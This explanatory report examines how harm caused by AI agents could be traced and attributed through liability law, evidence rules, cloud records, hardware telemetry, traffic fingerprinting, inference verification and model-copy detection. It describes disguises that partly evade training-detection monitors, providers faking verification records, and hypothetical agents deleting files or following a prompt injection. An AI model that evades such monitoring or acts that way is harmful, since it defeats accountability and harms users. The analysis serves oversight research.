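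Suppose instead that Errand, while filing a customer's receipts, deleted ten years of family photographs. The customer could sue Errand's maker without knowing which model deleted them, because the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for the whole product. The maker would also remain liable for a defect it introduced by changing the model in an update. The model's developer, as the maker of a component, could also be liable if a defect in the model had made Errand defective. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product.

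These presumptions help a claimant prove a defect or its effects, but the claimant must already know whose product it was. If they cannot identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU, the directive lets them ask the product's distributor. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record and disclose

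The EU's AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but it could give them better evidence. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, must record events automatically. The companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

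Errand probably does not count as high-risk, so even after 2027 the Act would not require Errand's maker to keep a log of the fraudulent orders. Whether the evidence survives may depend on the company's own policy.

The Act's transparency duties cover more systems. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This would cover Errand's emails to the shop's staff, but probably not a form that it submits to the shop's server. Companies must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, though they have a few extra months to do this for systems already on the market. Neither duty requires a company to reveal which model or operator was involved.

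### Would a court accept a fingerprint?

In an American federal court, the shop would normally present a fingerprint through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the shop would have to show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it is wrong.

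The rules are less clear if no expert testifies. Judge Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a witness simply runs a program and presents the result. For example, an employee of the shop might run a classifier, print "GPT-5.4, 98%" and be unable to explain the result.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four conditions to such evidence. The advisory committee published it for comment in August 2025, then revised it in May 2026 so that an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the AI produced the result. The committee did not seek comment on the new version, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn about whether the rule is needed. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May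 that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Even so, the committee's draft notes are a good guide to how a judge might examine a fingerprint:

| What the judge would consider | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the training data represent this case? | The model responsible may be missing from the list of candidates |
| Did the tests resemble this case? | Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier did little better than guessing in a new harness |
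| Can others reproduce or audit the result? | The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model |
| Have independent experts evaluated the method? | LLMmap did far worse in Siposova's tests than in its developers' own |
| Can the other side learn how it works? | A bot-detection company may refuse to reveal its method to fraudsters |

Under the draft notes, judges should usually reject a program's result if nobody can explain how the program reached it, although studies showing a low error rate could justify accepting it. Simple clues would therefore be easier to defend in court than a score based on 41 measurements. For example, an expert could show the lines of code behind Skyvern's unusual way of typing, then show the same pattern in the shop's records, though this would identify only the harness.

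A provider's log would probably be easier to use than either. Someone has to vouch that the log is genuine, and Furman notes that the standard for authenticity is significantly lower than the standard for reliability. The other side could still object that the log was inaccurate or that a thief had been using the account.

### When nobody can name the source

If the shop cannot name anyone, in the United States it could sue an unnamed defendant, "John Doe", and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the companies likely to know who that is. English courts can make a similar order, known as a Norwich Pharmacal order, against a company that was innocently caught up in the wrongdoing. A fingerprint too weak to prove the case could still be very useful here, because the shop only needs a good reason to ask a particular provider about particular orders placed with the shop.

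Subpoenas target the actual wrongdoer, but they can also expose innocent people. In *Silencing John Doe* (2000), the legal scholar Lyrissa Lidsky warned that companies were using lawsuits against unnamed defendants to intimidate online critics. A person's conversations with an agent may reveal far more than a forum post, so judges have good reason to demand solid evidence and limit requests to the relevant account and times. A subpoena also won't help if the operator ran an open-weight model on a private machine.

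The law could instead make operators liable for whatever their agents do. Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI to an employee, whose employer must pay for wrongs committed at work even if the employer was not at fault. This seems fair when the operator chose the task and stood to benefit. The shop also would not need to know which model had acted.

Holding the operator liable would still require finding the operator, who might have no money. Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help with careless operators, but criminals would not buy it. Operator liability would also be hard on an honest customer whose agent followed a prompt injection that only the developer or harness maker could have prevented.

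A third approach divides the loss among the possible sources. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy sue several manufacturers without knowing which one had made the pills. Each would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

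David Rosenberg (1984), writing in the *Harvard Law Review* about mass exposure to harmful products, supported making companies pay in proportion to the probability that they had caused the harm. Otherwise, a company that causes many injuries may never pay if it is less than 50% likely to have caused each one. Suppose a reliable fingerprint gave a 61% chance that the source was GPT-5.4, 25% that it was a Claude model and 14% that it was a Gemini model. OpenAI would pay £2,196 of the shop's £3,600, Anthropic £900 and Google £504.

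Two of those companies would be paying for something their models did not do. Courts have often resisted basing liability on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said a bus had forced her car off the road, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. Massachusetts' highest court held that this was not enough to show that the bus was the company's.

A bigger obstacle for the shop is that it would still have to prove that each company was at fault or had supplied a defective model. Both hunters had been careless, and all the drug companies had sold the same harmful drug, but a company does nothing wrong merely by offering a model that a fraudster could have used.

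If it could, sharing the loss would at least encourage providers to keep good records, since a provider could avoid paying by showing that none of its accounts had placed the orders. The developer of an open-weight model would have no such records.

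## Can the computers running an unidentified model be found?

A fraudster who runs an open-weight model needs no provider, but still needs a computer to run it on. Fast AI chips are expensive, so many people rent them from cloud companies, which keep records of what they rent out. Compute governance means applying rules to AI through control over AI hardware and knowledge of who uses it and for what. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) quotes Heim and colleagues, who describe cloud hosts as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of such rules. Most proposals concern very large training runs, but a rule about any use of a model is hard to enforce without a way to trace the activity to a machine and the machine to a customer.

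### From an address to a customer

Suppose the intruder who copied the garden shop's database used an open-weight model. The shop's log contains a network address, and public registries show which company controls that address. If the company is a cloud host, it may be able to look up which customer had the address at 03:14:07 UTC. The exact time matters because hosts reassign addresses. The customer's record may include a name, a payment card and the network address they logged in from.

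That machine probably ran only the harness, which doesn't need an AI chip. The model may have been on another machine, rented from a different company. If the first company logs its customers' connections, the logs should include one to the model's server, and the investigators can then ask the second company who rented that server.

Hosts already keep many of these records for billing and security, but a customer may have given a false name, just as they may to a model provider.

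### Do cloud companies have to check who their customers are?

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed similar rules that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the proposal also covered proxy services, which attackers often use to hide their IP addresses.

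The proposal appears to have stalled. It rested partly on an executive order on AI that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the proposal as not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. Without such a rule, hosts largely decide for themselves how carefully to check their customers.

In November 2026, BIS issued a different rule that gives some data centres a reason to examine their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm reports that the rule took effect on 19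 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay for the data centres.

To comply, data centres will have to find out who owns their large corporate customers. This probably won't help the garden shop, which wants to know who rented one or two servers for a weekend.

### What a host can infer without reading the data

A host knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a job:

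operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A customer using 10,000 of them at 40% of capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. The rescinded order required developers to report training runs that used more than that number of operations. The host would still need to know whether the chips were training a model, running one (inference), or doing something unrelated to AI.

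Training leaves a different physical pattern from inference. Both calculate the model's output, but training also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much computing as calculating the output.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work.

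They also tried 20 kinds of disguise, testing the classifier on each kind after training it on the others. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but was below 90% for five kinds and about 43% for the hardest.

A cloud host can take these readings itself, but a regulator checking the host would have to trust software that the host controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cables. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of measurements, even for models absent from the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

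Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69%. A classifier trained on other disguises caught at least 99% of training runs under three of the four disguises tested, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. The researchers raised this to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the drop in power, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so a new disguise might evade it more often. They also tested only one chip, and a regulator would need physical access to every machine it monitored this way.

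These classifiers are research prototypes for detecting whether a machine is training a model or running one. The shop's intruder was running a model, as thousands of honest customers do, so a correct label of "inference" would not single out the intruder's machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful for regulation as models do more of their computing while answering.

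### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many services send a model's reply while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone carrying the traffic can see the size and timing of each data packet. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested whether the time between tokens identifies the model. They ran 16 small models on the same graphics card. The average time ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.9 milliseconds for one with 9 billion.

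Network delays blurred these differences when the traffic crossed the internet between Qatar and Sweden. So the researchers calculated 36 features of the packets' timing and size in half-second windows, and trained a neural network on them. They then applied the method to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models on their own server. The best clues were bursts, meaning runs of packets travelling in the same direction.

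*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system for identifying the agent application rather than the model. AgentPrint counts packets and measures the amount of data in short slices of time. An agent that makes pictures, for example, produces some text, a pause, and then a large burst of data.

| Study | Candidates | Main result | Under harder conditions |
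|---|---|---|---|
| Alhazbi and colleagues | 10 commercial models | F1 of 0.85 on a different day | 0.74 on a network in another country; 0.71 through a VPN |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 10 small models | 97.7% accuracy | 69.5% when the prompts were reworded |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 agents | Macro F1 of 0.87 | Median F1 above 0.80 when unknown agents were included |

The timing pattern depends on the whole system serving the model. Alhazbi and colleagues' small models ran about ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on their graphics card, so an investigator would need recordings from similar hardware.

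An internet provider seldom needs traffic analysis to recognise a well-known service, because the connection's destination usually identifies it. Traffic analysis could help when a VPN or an unfamiliar rented server hides the destination, but then the model may not be among the candidates. The garden shop could not use this method, because the traffic between harness and model never reaches the shop.

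The risk to ordinary users is more immediate. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the agents that person had opened over time. For 49 real users, the right group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models.

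Providers can make this harder by sending several tokens together and padding packets to standard sizes, as many already do. This hides the length of individual words but not the pauses and bursts of a longer task. Hiding those requires adding dummy packets, which uses more data, or delaying real ones, which slows the service.

### Checking that the declared model did the work

If investigators find whoever hosts the model, the host may tell them which model was running. Inference verification checks that claim by recomputing a sample of the outputs on a trusted computer. This is stricter than audits of resellers, which only test whether an endpoint's replies are statistically similar to the genuine model's.

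Running the model again is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations, which affects the rounding, can change with the server's workload. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 attempts, even though it always chose the most likely token.

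Most services also choose tokens partly at random. *DiFR*'s solution is for the provider and the checker to share a seed, a number that makes a computer produce the same "random" values each time. For each possible token i, both calculate

total(i) = model's score(i) + temperature × random value(i)

and choose the token with the highest total. The temperature sets how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the model gives "hedge" a score of 2.0 and "garden" 1.7, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces random values of 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the next word should be "garden". If the provider's output has "hedge" instead, the discrepancy is 0.2. Rounding can cause an occasional small discrepancy, but many large ones suggest a different model or different settings.

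In tests, honest providers and checkers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999.

A checker can recompute a random sample of a provider's replies rather than all of them. If 1% of the replies came from another model and the check recognised every such reply it tested, a sample of 300 would reveal the substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

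Anyone can use *DiFR*'s published code to spot-check open-weight models at a temperature of zero, when tokens are not chosen at random. Checking a closed model also requires its weights (the trained parameters), which the developer will rarely share. Some researchers have proposed mathematical proofs that would not require trust, but one such system would take about 18 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters.

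Other methods compare the model's internal calculations with a record that the provider supplies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the declared model and submit the resulting record, which would match even though the model had not written the text.

### Was the model copied from another?

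A host might find that a customer is running a model under an unfamiliar name. If someone stole the model or broke its licence, the original developer will want to know and may be able to help trace the copy.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that comparing two models' weights shows with almost perfect accuracy whether one is a modified copy of the other. A modified copy keeps much of the original, while independently trained models end up with very different weights. The comparison requires the suspect model's files, which investigators may have only after seizing the server.

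Tests that use only the model's answers are less reliable. Shao and colleagues' method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a question with synonyms and measures how much the answer changes. If Δx is the change in the question and Δy the change in the answer, both expressed as lists of numbers, then

Δy ≈ J × Δx

where J is a table showing how sensitive the model is to each kind of change. Similar tables suggest a common origin. ZeroPrint did better than earlier tests of this kind on a standard benchmark. The researchers also proved that sensitivities carry more information about the parameters than the answers do, but only for a single simplified unit of a neural network.

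A developer can prepare for theft by training a model to give particular answers to secret questions. *Hey, That's My Model!* describes a way to link the questions and answers cryptographically, so that nobody else can easily claim the model by inventing a pair that happens to work.

Copying may also be legal. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that the flagship model one company sold under its own brand was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. Many open-weight licences allow companies to rebrand a model in this way. Even when a test proves that a model was stolen, it identifies the original model but not who stole it.

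### Where the trail can end

Many smaller open-weight models can run on a gaming computer. If the intruder ran one at home, no hosting company would have a customer record. Most governance proposals exclude consumer hardware, and monitoring it would mean monitoring millions of households.

An intruder can also connect through a chain of rented servers in different countries. Each host may keep different records, delete them at different times and be subject to different courts. If investigators have a 70% chance of getting a useful answer from each of four hosts, and the chances are independent, they will trace the whole chain only 24% of the time. Even then, the last customer record may name someone whose account the intruder had stolen.

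Stricter identity checks and longer retention would improve those odds, but they would also leave cloud companies with detailed records of many innocent people, which hackers or governments could misuse. A host could reduce that risk by keeping connection logs for a short, fixed period and preserving specific ones when a victim reports an attack. This would help the garden shop only if it noticed the theft before the logs were deleted.
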